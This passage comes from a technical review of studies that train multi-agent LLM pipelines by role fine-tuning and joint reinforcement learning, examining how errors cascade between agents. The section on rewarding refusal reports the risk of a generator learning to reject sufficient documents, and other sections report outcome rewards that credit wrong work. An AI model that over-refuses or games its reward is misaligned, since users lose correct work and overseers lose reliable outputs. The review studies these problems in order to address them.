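Two groups in 2024 tested role training on whole systems of agents, as did Zhao and colleagues and Subramaniam and colleagues. In *Small LLMs Are Weak Tool Learners*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) split the use of software tools among a planner that decides what to do next, a caller that writes the request to the tool, and a summarizer that writes the answer. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a generator that answers a question, a verifier that criticises the answer, and a refiner that writes the final version.

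| Study | Was one model trained for all roles as a comparison? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Yes, on the combined data of all roles | Accuracy and invented tool names at each step; final results with live tools and on other benchmarks |
| Motwani and colleagues | No | Final accuracy, and answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong |
| Subramaniam and colleagues | Yes, but without examples of corrected answers | Final accuracy and diversity of answers |
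| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, on the combined data of all roles | Final accuracy, and right answers that a judge accepted |

None of the four planted a known error and followed it downstream, so none measured a cascade directly.

Shen and colleagues come closest to measuring e, because they counted how often a model tried to use a tool that doesn't exist. Their agents ran on LLaMA-2, an open model from 2023. With the 7-billion-weight version, a single model trained to do the whole job invented a tool name in 2.32% of cases, while the role-trained agents did so in 0.57%. A single model trained on the data for all three roles, and used in each of them, did no better than the model trained to do the whole job, at 2.96%.

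The order of training mattered a great deal. The successful agents first trained on the entire task, and then each copy trained on its own role. When each agent trained on its role alone, the rate of invented names was 7.71%, more than three times that of the single model. An agent that has seen only its own part of the work may not learn enough about what the other parts need.

The step-by-step test compared each output with a recorded reference, and no tools ran. The agents must therefore have worked from recorded histories, not from the results of their own earlier mistakes. On another benchmark, ToolAlpaca, GPT-4 judged the final answers and accepted 35% of those from the role-trained agents, 18% from the model trained on combined role data and 11% from the single model. These results are better evidence about the whole system, but they don't show whether the agents made fewer errors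 or recovered from more of them.

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. For college science questions, a physicist or chemist agent analysed the problem, a mathematician did the calculations and a summarizer wrote the answer. For PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, an analyst summarised the source text and a solver answered from the summary.

| Pipeline | Physics | Chemistry | PubMedQA |
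|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 30.84% | 50.77% | 71.80% |
| GPT-3.5, trained by role | 33.64% | 56.92% | 74.20% |
| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 42.06% | 49.23% | 70.60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trained by role | 46.73% | 60.00% | 73.40% |

Role training helped in every case, but the science tests were small. The percentages correspond to 107 physics questions and 65 chemistry questions, so the GPT-3.5 pipeline answered three more physics questions correctly, and the largest improvement in the table was seven more correct answers, in chemistry. On PubMedQA, which has 500 test questions, the gains were 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points.

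On PubMedQA, Zhao and colleagues also trained a single model on the data from both roles. It scored 70.4% with GPT-3.5, below the untrained pipeline, and 72.0% with GPT-4o mini. Training a separate model for each role scored 3.8 points higher with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 points higher with GPT-4o mini. The 1.4-point difference is seven questions, which could easily be chance.

The comparison in *Multiagent Finetuning* covers more models. Three agents answer a question, read summaries of one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Although this is a debate rather than a pipeline, the revising agents also read work that may be wrong. Subramaniam and colleagues trained separate models for the first answers and the revisions, then compared this setup with one fine-tuned model that took every part in the debate.

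The separate models scored higher than the single model in all 12 combinations of four base models and three sets of mathematics problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the lead ranged from 2.0 points for Phi-3 to 5.0 points for LLaMA-3. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but 12 results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also widened with more training. Phi-3's score on MATH rose from 58.8% to 66.0% over five rounds, while the single model stopped improving after the first.

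However, the single model was trained on answers that matched the majority, but not on the sequences in which an agent corrected an initially wrong answer. The separate models' advantage could therefore come from their separate weights or from those extra examples. Training a single model on all the data would have distinguished these explanations.

### Gains that depend on voting

Motwani and colleagues report the clearest case in which training did little to improve a single run of a pipeline. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in two stages. In the first, each agent imitated successful examples. In the second, the verifier and the refiner also learned through direct preference optimization, using pairs of outputs in which one was better than the other. The table gives the pipeline's accuracy for a single run and for a majority vote over three runs.

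| Test | Untrained, one run | Imitation only, one run | Both stages, one run | Untrained, with vote | Both stages, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.75% | 80.00% | 83.50% | 87.00% | 90.50% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.50% | 75.50% | 77.50% | 79.00% | 81.50% |
| MATH | 51.75% | 52.50% | 52.25% | 53.50% | 57.25% |

With one run, full training made almost no difference, and training by imitation alone lowered the score on two of the three tests. The trained pipeline scored higher only with the vote over three runs. Results usually varied by about 1.5 to 4 points between repetitions, so the small differences in the table mean little. But the contrast between one run and three appears on every test.

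Motwani and colleagues explain that the trained agents solve questions that no other version solves, but occasionally hallucinate. A vote over three runs removes errors that occur in only one of them, so the trained pipeline's remaining errors seem less consistent than the untrained pipeline's. This helps a developer who can run the pipeline three times, but not a company that runs its contract pipeline once per contract.

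The result was different for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a smaller model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. One run of the trained pipeline scored 71.0% on GSM8K, compared with 60.5% for the untrained one. Llama 3.1 8B's developer had already trained it extensively to follow instructions, so it may have had less to gain. Current models have had even more of this training.

### Training only some of the agents

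Both *MALT* and *SiriuS* include tests that replace one trained agent with its untrained version, and some of these mixed systems did worse than a system with no trained agents. A developer with a limited budget who trains only the agent that fails most often might therefore make the system worse.

On CommonsenseQA, the untrained *MALT* pipeline with voting scored 79.0%. With two trained agents and one untrained, it scored between 75.5% and 78.75%, depending on which agent was untrained. On MATH, all the mixed pipelines outscored the untrained one. The differences are within the usual variation, so they are only weak evidence.

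Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect in a system with an actor that answers PubMedQA questions, a judge that decides whether each answer is right, and a critic that gives feedback on answers the judge rejects. With GPT-3.5, training all three agents raised accuracy from 47.6% to 50.6%, but training only the actor and critic lowered it to 40.2%. With GPT-4o mini, training only the judge and critic lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 54.4%.

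Agents trained on the same successful runs probably adapt to one another's style, so an untrained agent handles their output less well. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains one agent needs to test the whole pipeline afterwards.

### Practice with faulty inputs

Some of these studies did give later agents faulty inputs to train on. In *MALT*, the untrained generator answers each training question three times. The verifier criticises every answer three times, and the refiner writes three final versions for every critique, which makes 27 final versions per question. The verifier therefore trains on the generator's real mistakes, as in DAgger. A critique counts as good if more than half of the final versions based on it are right, and the verifier is trained to prefer good critiques of an answer to bad ones.

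The same rule can reward a generator for a wrong first answer, because it counts a first answer as good if more than half of the nine final versions produced from it are right. The generator may then learn to make errors that the refiner usually repairs, which does no harm as long as the refiner keeps repairing them.

Motwani and colleagues report that the trained agents changed wrong answers to right ones much more often than the reverse. On MATH, with voting, accuracy was 53.5% after the generator, 55.75% after the verifier and 57.25% after the refiner. Without training, replacing a single model with the three-agent pipeline raised accuracy only from 52.5% to 53.5%. Most of the benefit of training therefore seems to come after the first agent, which is the best evidence in these studies that role training can raise r.

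The conditions were favourable, though, because every agent had the original question and could solve it again. *MALT* also collected its data only once, from an untrained generator, so the verifier never trained on the mistakes of the trained generator it would work with.

The revising agents in *Multiagent Finetuning*, called critics, train on two kinds of examples. In a share w of them, an agent starts with an answer that differs from the majority's and ends with the majority's answer. In the rest, it has the majority's answer throughout. The second kind matters because a critic trained only on errors might learn to change every answer. Zhao and colleagues tested an untrained method that does revise nearly every answer, and with GPT-3.5 it was right on only 16.4% of questions.

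In Subramaniam and colleagues' system, LLaMA-3 scored 57.4% on MATH with trained critics and 50.5% without any critics, slightly below the 51.6% of an untrained debate. This suggests that practice in revising mattered more than practice in answering. But this comparison removed the critics altogether. Setting w to zero instead would show how much of the gain came from the examples of corrected errors.

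This training also had no answer key, so the majority's answer was treated as correct. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions, nearly half of LLaMA-3's labels on MATH were wrong, as were about four fifths of the weaker Mistral model's. Some critics must have learned from cases where an agent gave up a right answer to join a wrong majority. Accuracy still rose, but in a pipeline where agents share a mistake, this kind of training would teach them to agree on it.

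In Zhao and colleagues' system with a judge, training improved the acceptance of right answers more than the correction of wrong ones. With GPT-4o mini, the share of questions that the actor got right and the judge accepted rose from 51.6% to 59.8%. The share answered correctly after a revision hardly changed, from 6.6% to 7.0%, and it includes right answers that the judge rejected by mistake and the actor then gave again. The system improved because the actor produced more right answers and the judge accepted more of them, which is a gain in e.

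Research on training data has begun to treat recovery from mistakes as a separate skill. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents prepare data to train a model, the agents may write examples of failed runs and of recovery. In a recovery example, a model recognises that its work has gone wrong, changes its plan and finishes the task with new evidence. These examples cover one model's mistakes in its own long task. To train an agent for a pipeline, a developer would need examples in which another agent passes it a mistake with no sign that anything went wrong.

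The developer would also have to choose what share of the examples should contain an error. If half of the analyst's training forms were wrong but only one in ten were wrong in use, the analyst might learn to doubt correct forms. Its recovery rate would rise, but so would its origination rate, because it would change or reject correct work.

### Fine-tuning as a cause of hallucination

Training by example can also make a model hallucinate more, even if every example is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this by having PaLM 2, a Google model, answer questions from memory, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked it each question 170 times with varied prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned it on sets of examples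 with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at answering other questions. Across all the training runs, test accuracy followed the line

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, as shares of the training set. Each additional tenth of the set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts cost about 0.8 percentage points.

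The training also made the model worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, it correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions it had reliably got right before. After the same amount of training on facts it already knew well, it correctly answered 98.4% of them. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training on the unknown set early, after 5 to 10 passes, the model correctly answered 95.6%. Removing the unknown facts from the training data also prevented most of the harm.

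Later studies agree on the effect and have looked for its cause. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trace it mainly to interference between new facts and similar facts the model already stores. The more these facts overlap, the more the model forgets. *PRISM* (2026) describes another problem from earlier research, in which training a model on facts it has stored only weakly leads it to give generic, plausible answers even when it has the right one stored.

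Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the harm:

- Kaplan and colleagues penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier outputs as it trains, which lets it learn new facts and keep the old ones. If the role requires no new facts, they freeze some of the weights instead.
- *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds a small number of known facts near the end of training.
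- Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, rewrite the training examples so that they contain only claims the base model can recall consistently. With Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, this reduced false statements the most among the methods they compared, and made the models better at declining questions they couldn't answer.

The finding points to a risk in one popular way of building specialists, which is to train a small model to imitate a large model's outputs. The large model has learned more facts, so its outputs will contain some that the small model lacks. Belcak and colleagues suggest this as one option for training small agents. Becker and colleagues' results imply that the developer should first remove those facts from the training examples.

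How much this matters probably depends on the role. These studies tested models that answer from memory, while an extractor takes most of its facts from the document it is given. A writer that explains why costs rose is at greater risk, because a good explanation in the training data may rely on knowledge of the company that isn't in the writer's input. Zhao and colleagues' repaired runs carry a similar risk. The extra agent has the right answer, so its feedback can lead another agent to a conclusion that the input doesn't support, and the rewriting step then removes the evidence of that feedback.

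## Training the agents together by reinforcement learning

Agents trained on successful runs practise mostly on correct inputs. Reinforcement learning on whole runs avoids this, because each agent works on what the other agents currently write, including their mistakes. But a reward based on the final outcome doesn't show which agent was responsible for it.

### One score for every agent

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. The developer runs the whole pipeline N times on one task and scores each final answer, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If Rᵢ is the score of run i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all N scores, the advantage of run i is

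Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ

Every output in run i gets this advantage, whichever agent wrote it. Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but it limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one probability. If all N runs succeed or all N fail, the agents learn nothing from the task.

Suppose a developer trains the contract pipeline this way and gives the reviewer the contract. In eight runs on the same contract, the extractor copies the right start date five times and the wrong one three times. Five runs end with the right deadline, so μ is 0.625 and σ is about 0.48.

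| Start date on the form | What happened next | Runs | Extractor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The memo gave the right deadline | 4 | +0.77 |
| Right | The analyst miscounted the months and nobody noticed | 1 | −1.29 |
| Wrong | The reviewer corrected the memo | 1 | +0.77 |
| Wrong | Nobody noticed | 2 | −1.29 |

Training reinforces one wrong date as strongly as each of four right ones, and it discourages one right date because the analyst made a mistake. The average signal is still positive for right dates (+0.36) and negative for wrong ones (−0.60), so the extractor should improve over many runs.

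How fast an agent improves depends on the agents after it. In the two-rate model, handing on correct work instead of faulty work raises the chance of a right final answer by (1 − e − r)ᵏ, where k is the number of agents still to come. With e = 0.10 and r = 0.30, the gain is 100 percentage points for the last of four agents and 22 for the first. If the later agents never repaired anything (r = 0), the first agent's gain would be 73 points. So the better the later agents are at repairing errors, the less the first agent learns from an outcome reward to avoid them.

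An outcome reward can also teach agents to repair faulty inputs, because an agent that does so scores better than one that passes the error on. But this works only if the agent can make the repair. Without the contract, the reviewer would fail every run with a wrong start date, whatever it wrote, and would learn nothing about when to doubt a date.

### Comparing outputs that had the same input

When GRPO trains a single model, all the attempts start from the same prompt, so it can compare their rewards fairly. In a pipeline, only the first agent is sure to get the same input in every run. An analyst that receives a wrong form and does its arithmetic perfectly still gets a negative advantage, because the analyst in other runs had a better form.

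*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares only outputs that an agent wrote from the same prompt. At each turn, an agent writes four candidate outputs, and training compares their scores. The run continues from the highest-scoring candidate, and the next agent writes four more.

They also give each agent a reward for its own work:

reward = α × team reward + local reward

where α, which they set to 1, controls how much the team's result counts. One of their pipelines has a coder that writes a program and a tester that writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of a set of trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward depends on whether a program known to be correct passes the tester's own tests. A tester that writes a false test therefore loses reward even if the final program is right. To do the same for the contract pipeline, a developer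 would need the correct form for each contract as well as the correct deadline.

Continuing from the best candidate has a drawback for cascades, because the next agent trains on the best of four outputs but in ordinary use must work with the single output the previous agent produces. If an agent erred independently in 10% of its outputs, and the score always exposed the errors, all four candidates would be wrong only once in 10,000 turns. Real errors are less independent, but later agents would still get much less practice with faulty inputs than they need.

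Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, keep the outcome reward and change only the comparison. They calculate the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ separately for each agent k, over the outputs that this agent wrote:

A = (R − μₖ)/σₖ

This matters when some agents act more often than others. Suppose seven of eight runs succeed, and a search agent acts once in a successful run and four times in the failed one. With the overall mean and standard deviation, its one successful output gets an advantage of +0.38 and each of the other four gets −2.65. The average square of these numbers is 5.6, compared with 1 for an agent that acts once in every run. Feng and colleagues show that an agent's updates grow with this quantity, which equals

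[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²]/σ²

and that such large updates can destabilise training. With its own mean and standard deviation, the search agent's advantages become +2.0 and −0.5, and their average square is 1.

Compared with plain GRPO, this change raised average accuracy by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search questions. But if every agent acts once per run, as in the contract pipeline, all the agents have the same mean and standard deviation, so the change has no effect. It also does not reduce the credit problem, since a wrong form in a successful run still gets a positive advantage.

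### Large gains on planning

Zhao, Hu and colleagues trained two-agent pipelines of Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion (1.7B) and 8 billion (8B) weights. They report that accuracy on long planning tasks rose from 14.0–47.0% for a single trained model to 96.0–99.5% for a trained pipeline. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

| Task and model size | Single model, trained | Pipeline, untrained | Pipeline, plain GRPO | Their method, shared policy | Their method, separate policies |
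|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-Path (finding a route), 1.7B | 11.0 | 10.0 | 82.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Plan-Path, 8B | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes), 1.7B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Sokoban, 8B | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding), 1.7B | 18.8 | 19.0 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| CodeContests (coding), 8B | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
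| OlympiadBench (mathematics), 1.7B | 23.8 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 35.2 |
| OlympiadBench, 8B | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

The headline range combines different tasks. The 14.0% and 47.0% are the larger model's scores on Sokoban and Plan-Path, while the 99.5% comes from Sudoku, where the single trained model already scored 54.0%. The smaller model still failed almost 90% of Sokoban puzzles after training.

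Training may not explain the whole gain on planning. The untrained 8B pipeline already solved 71% of Plan-Path tasks, more than the trained single model. One agent in the pipeline used tools and the other checked the results and acted, while the single model only acted. During training, the agent with tools learned to write standard route-finding programs, which a model that only chooses moves can't use.

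A test on Plan-Path with the 1.7B model gives better evidence that training the agents together matters. Zhao, Hu and colleagues found that the pipeline scored 16.0% when they trained each agent alone and then combined them, but 96.0% when they trained the agents together. When they then swapped the two trained models, so that each did the other's job, the score fell to 6.0%.

The swap confirms that each model had specialised in its own role, but it doesn't mean that the roles need separate weights. A shared policy also scored 96.0% on this task.

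Whether shared or separate policies worked better depended on the task. With the 1.7B model, separate policies scored higher on all three coding tests, by 2.4 points on average, but 4.4 points lower on OlympiadBench. Zhao, Hu and colleagues suggest that a coder and a tester do very different work, while the two mathematics agents both reason about the problem and can learn from each other's data. With the 8B model, the two approaches scored within 0.2 points of each other on OlympiadBench, so sharing may help only small models.

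Joint training can also hurt performance. The 8B pipeline trained with plain GRPO scored lower than the untrained one on all six coding and mathematics tests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO comparing outputs generated from different inputs.

### The same-structure comparison

A pipeline may improve after joint training only because its model was trained on more mathematics problems. To rule this out, researchers can train one model alone on the same problems and then use it, without further training, in every role of the pipeline. If the jointly trained pipeline outperforms the one built from that model, the agents must have learned something from working together.

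Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, made this comparison for 36 trained pipelines. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, mathematics and coding problems, shared and separate policies, and three arrangements of agents:

- In the loop, a generator answers the problem and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with comments. The generator gets up to three attempts on mathematics and two on code.
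- In the vote, three generators answer independently and an aggregator chooses or combines their answers.
- In the team, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

The pipeline ran eight times on each problem, and every agent received the outcome reward, compared within its own role as in *Dr. MAS*. Each policy was a LoRA adapter. The table gives the percentage accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems.

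| Arrangement and model size | Untrained | Trained together, shared policy | Trained together, separate policies | Trained alone, placed in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, 0.6B | 11.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Loop, 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Loop, 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Vote, 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Vote, 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Vote, 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
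| Team, 0.6B | 13.0 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Team, 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Team, 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |

All 36 pipelines improved over their untrained versions, but most of the improvement did not depend on training the agents together. At 1.7B, the loop with separate policies rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, a gain of 28.9 points. When Zeng and colleagues trained the same model alone to give a single response, its score rose from 25.9% to 49.9%, a gain of 24.0 points.

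Only the loop with separate policies clearly beat the same-structure comparison, by 3 to 9 percentage points on mathematics. On code, it scored 4.0 points higher at 0.6B and 3.1 higher at 1.7B, but 9.0 lower at 4B. That 4B run ended earlier than the matching run with a shared policy, which may explain part of the shortfall. For the vote and the team, a model trained alone did as well or better.

These results seem to contradict the Plan-Path test, where agents trained alone worked badly together, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. On Plan-Path, one agent writes a program and another has to interpret its output, and training alone gave neither any practice at this exchange. In Zeng and colleagues' vote, each generator only has to solve the problem, so training alone already prepares it for that role.

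### What the trained evaluator caught

The loop has a reviewing role, so it could show whether joint training raises recovery. Zeng and colleagues capped each response on mathematics at 5,120 tokens, and many first attempts hit that limit before reaching an answer. The table shows how many first attempts the evaluator sent back, with unfinished and finished attempts listed separately.

| Model size and training | Unfinished attempts sent back | Finished wrong answers sent back | Finished right answers sent back |
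|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | 0 of 49 | 22 of 987 | 0 of 376 |
| 1.7B, separate policies | 683 of 756 | 2 of 99 | 0 of 550 |
| 1.7B, shared policy | 686 of 714 | 12 of 145 | 29 of 544 |
| 4B, untrained | 52 of 52 | 464 of 692 | 137 of 668 |
| 4B, separate policies | 837 of 837 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 548 |
| 4B, shared policy | 370 of 373 | 115 of 200 | 474 of 836 |

The loop that gained most from training together used 1.7B models with separate policies. Its evaluator sent back 90% of the unfinished attempts but only two of the 99 finished wrong answers, and none of the 99 ended up right. Finished wrong answers are the ones that cascade, because the next agent can mistake them for good work. Even ordinary software can easily recognise an unfinished answer.

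A simple rule of retrying every attempt that ran out of space could therefore replace the evaluator at the two larger sizes. When Zeng and colleagues made this change, accuracy was 60.4% at 1.7B, compared with 57.6% with the trained evaluator, and 74.9% at 4B, compared with 75.2%. At 0.6B the evaluator added 5.2 points, but often by solving the problem itself. In 344 of the 408 runs where the loop corrected a first attempt, the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did.

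The evaluator probably ignored mistakes in finished answers because of how it was rewarded. It was trained on the final result, so sending an answer back earned a reward only if the generator then got it right, and the generator almost never corrected an answer it had finished. The untrained 4B evaluator sent back two thirds of the finished wrong answers, but the loop corrected only 41 of 690, and 37 right answers became wrong.

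The generator learned something more useful for a pipeline, which was to finish an answer mainly when it was likely to be right. Otherwise, it reached the length limit and got another attempt. At 1.7B, the number of finished wrong first attempts fell from 987 to 99, and the share of finished answers that were right rose from 28% to 85%. Training therefore replaced many wrong answers with visibly unfinished ones, so fewer convincing errors enter the pipeline. This benefit depends on the length limit and the chance to try again.

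Raising the token limit for a single answer gave much of the same benefit as the trained loop. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the limit to 10,240 tokens for the 1.7B model trained alone, it scored 57.4% and used about 4,000 tokens per problem. The trained loop scored 57.6% and used about 7,500. The 4B model trained alone scored 76.3% with triple the token limit, slightly more than the loop. The loop kept a clear lead only at 0.6B, where it scored 39.5% and the model trained alone scored 34.6%.

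### Wrong work that earned a reward

Zeng and colleagues also measured how often an outcome reward reinforces bad work. They graded each generator's or worker's answer separately from the pipeline's final answer. On mathematics, 25% of the rewarded outputs were wrong in the vote, 30% in the loop and 36% in the team. Almost all the wrong outputs in the loop were unfinished attempts, while about two thirds of those in the vote were finished answers that the aggregator had not chosen.

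The agents that solve the problems were also weaker than a model trained alone. Averaged over the checkpoints that Zeng and colleagues sampled during training, generators in the vote were 9.7 percentage points less accurate on mathematics, and workers in the team were 11.8 points less accurate. First attempts in the loop were 9.2 points less accurate, but this comparison is less fair because the generator had learned to leave difficult answers unfinished. On code, where pipelines rarely earned a reward for unfinished work, the gaps were 1.6 to 3.5 points.

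Rewarding each generator for its own answer raised the vote's best accuracy at 1.7B from 50.9% to 56.0%. After that peak, the generators still fell behind the model trained alone, so misplaced credit was only part of the cause.

### How shared and separate policies go wrong

When the roles share a policy, their training signals compete for influence over the same weights. Zeng and colleagues average the training signal over the tokens of each output, so a short output counts as much as a long one. When the 1.7B model was used for voting on mathematics, the aggregator wrote about 163 tokens and each generator about 2,241. Each aggregator token therefore counted about 14 times as much as a generator token.

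The aggregator wrote one of the four outputs in each run but accounted for 76% to 90% of the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes the model, so the generators, which do most of the work, learned slowly. When Zeng and colleagues gave longer outputs more weight, the shared policy reached 90% of its gain after 136 training steps instead of 281. Separate policies took 109 steps.

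With separate policies, accuracy often fell after its peak. The 1.7B vote fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. The 4B vote fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The generators' word choices became more random, and more of their answers hit the length limit.

Part of the cause was that the training software updated an adapter once for every 512 outputs. The three generators shared an adapter and together wrote 1,536 outputs per training step, so the software updated their adapter three times and the aggregator's once. When Zeng and colleagues combined the three updates into one, the pipeline kept improving for much longer and reached 60.9% at step 470.

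This setting may have made joint training look worse than it is. With combined updates, the vote scored 54.2% at step 300, four points above the comparison with the same structure, but a majority vote over three answers from the model trained alone scored 57.8%.

A chain with one agent per role would not have three agents updating the same adapter, but its accuracy could still fall. The 1.7B loop with separate policies didn't have three agents updating one adapter either, and its accuracy fell from 57.6% to about 54% between steps 260 and 370. The shared policy with adjusted weights also declined. A developer therefore needs to test the whole pipeline throughout training and keep the version that scores best.

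Zeng and colleagues trained each of the 36 pipelines only once, so small differences in the table may be due to the random seed. They also chose each pipeline's best version using the same problems on which they report its accuracy, which makes the scores slightly too high. They treat differences below about two points as ties. The loop's advantage on mathematics is more convincing because it appeared at all three model sizes, but they used only one seed per size and one family of models.

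### Rewarding an agent for refusing

An evaluator that gets no reward for reporting errors might learn to report them if the reward changed. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) tried this in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, with a searcher that finds documents and a generator that uses them to answer a question. The generator may refuse to answer when it judges the documents insufficient, and a separate check tests whether they were insufficient.

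| Documents | What the generator does | Searcher's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Answers correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Answers wrongly | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Refuses | 0 | 1 |

The searcher is still rewarded when the generator misreads good documents, and the generator is still rewarded when the searcher fails, if it recognises the failure. Park and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of questions. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 45.6% for the best existing methods in their tests. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points when they rewarded the searcher only for correct final answers, and by 2.2 points when they rewarded it only for finding sufficient documents.

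A reward for refusing can also teach an agent to refuse too often. Because refusing is easier than answering a hard question, the generator may start to reject documents that are sufficient but messy. Park and colleagues analyse this with a model in which the generator answers only when the documents' difficulty is below a threshold. If no sufficient documents in training are harder than a level b, raising the threshold above b adds no right answers and loses the reward for refusing bad documents. The best threshold is therefore at or below b, even if the generator could answer harder questions.

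Their remedy is to add irrelevant documents to sufficient ones during training, which creates difficult cases where refusing is wrong. Without these cases, accuracy fell by 2.6 points. A developer who trains a reviewer to object to faulty memos would probably need something similar, such as sound memos that look suspicious.

Park and colleagues got their main results with a shared policy, but they also compared a shared adapter with dedicated adapters for the searcher and the generator. The shared adapter did slightly better early in training, perhaps because each role learned from the other's examples. The dedicated adapters later overtook it, and their lead kept growing. This result agrees with most of Zeng and colleagues' results on mathematics, though Park and colleagues made the comparison only with Qwen3-8B.

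Learning to refuse is closer to recovery than anything Zeng and colleagues' evaluator learned. When Park and colleagues made the generator answer questions it had refused, it was much less accurate, so the refusals did identify weak evidence. But the generator learned to notice missing information, not false information. It received the original documents and none of the searcher's writing, so a hallucination by the searcher could not reach it. The sufficiency check mostly tested whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the documents, and Park and colleagues leave misleading and conflicting evidence to future work. An analyst trained this way would judge the contract form with the wrong start date to be sufficient.

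### What the gains mean for cascades

Joint training clearly lowers the system's failure rate compared with an untrained pipeline. But none of these four studies planted an error and tracked what happened to it, so a higher final score could come from fewer new errors, better recovery from errors, or both. Zeng and colleagues' counts of individual outputs are the best evidence for telling these apart, and they point mainly to the generator making fewer convincing errors.

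The other arrangements show little sign of recovery from mistakes that earlier agents have already made. In the 1.7B vote, when two generators agreed on a wrong answer and the third was right, the untrained aggregator chose the right answer in 16 of 56 cases, and the aggregator trained with its own policy did so in 4 of 21. These numbers are small, but the trained aggregator also sided with two-to-one majorities more often overall, in 89% of cases compared with 73%. Following the majority works only when agents make different mistakes, and models with the same base often make the same ones.

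The team's synthesizer recovered from some failures. At the 1.7B model size, the final answer was right in 14% of runs even though all three workers were wrong or unfinished. But about 64% of the workers' outputs were unfinished by then, so the synthesizer may mostly have completed their work. When it wrote only a short answer, it repeated the workers' most common answer in 536 of 538 cases.

Faster agreement between agents isn't evidence of recovery either. Zhao, Hu and colleagues stop their coding and mathematics pipelines when the two agents agree, and training reduced the number of turns this took. They interpret the reduction as better collaboration, but it could also mean that one agent accepts the other's mistakes sooner.

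As joint training makes first attempts more accurate, the agents may get less practice at recovering from errors. By the end of training with separate policies, about 15% of finished first attempts were wrong with 1.7B models and 2% with 4B models. An evaluator that accepted every finished answer from the 4B generator would be right 98% of the time, so training did little to reward looking for mistakes. If the developer later replaced the generator with a less reliable model, or used the pipeline on unfamiliar documents, the evaluator could approve many more errors than it did in training.

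## Trials of changes to the pipeline that leave the models as they are

Fine-tuning several agents takes training data and computing time, and the developer may have to repeat it whenever a role or a base model changes. A developer can instead keep the models and change the pipeline, for example by altering what the agents pass on, what they can read or how often they repeat a step. Checks at handoffs and message screening are two such changes, and both kept many planted errors out of the final output in the injection experiments. If a pipeline change brings most of the benefit of fine-tuning with less data and computing time, there is little reason to fine-tune.

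### A structured record at each handoff

Barrak compared two versions of his chain of planner, executor and critic. In the simple version, each agent received the question and the current answer, and replied with a single letter. In the structured version, the software validated each agent's output and passed it on in a fixed format, and the critic received both earlier answers. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of multiple-choice questions: AGIEval (263 exam questions), PythonIO (127 programming questions) and LogiQA (283 logic questions).

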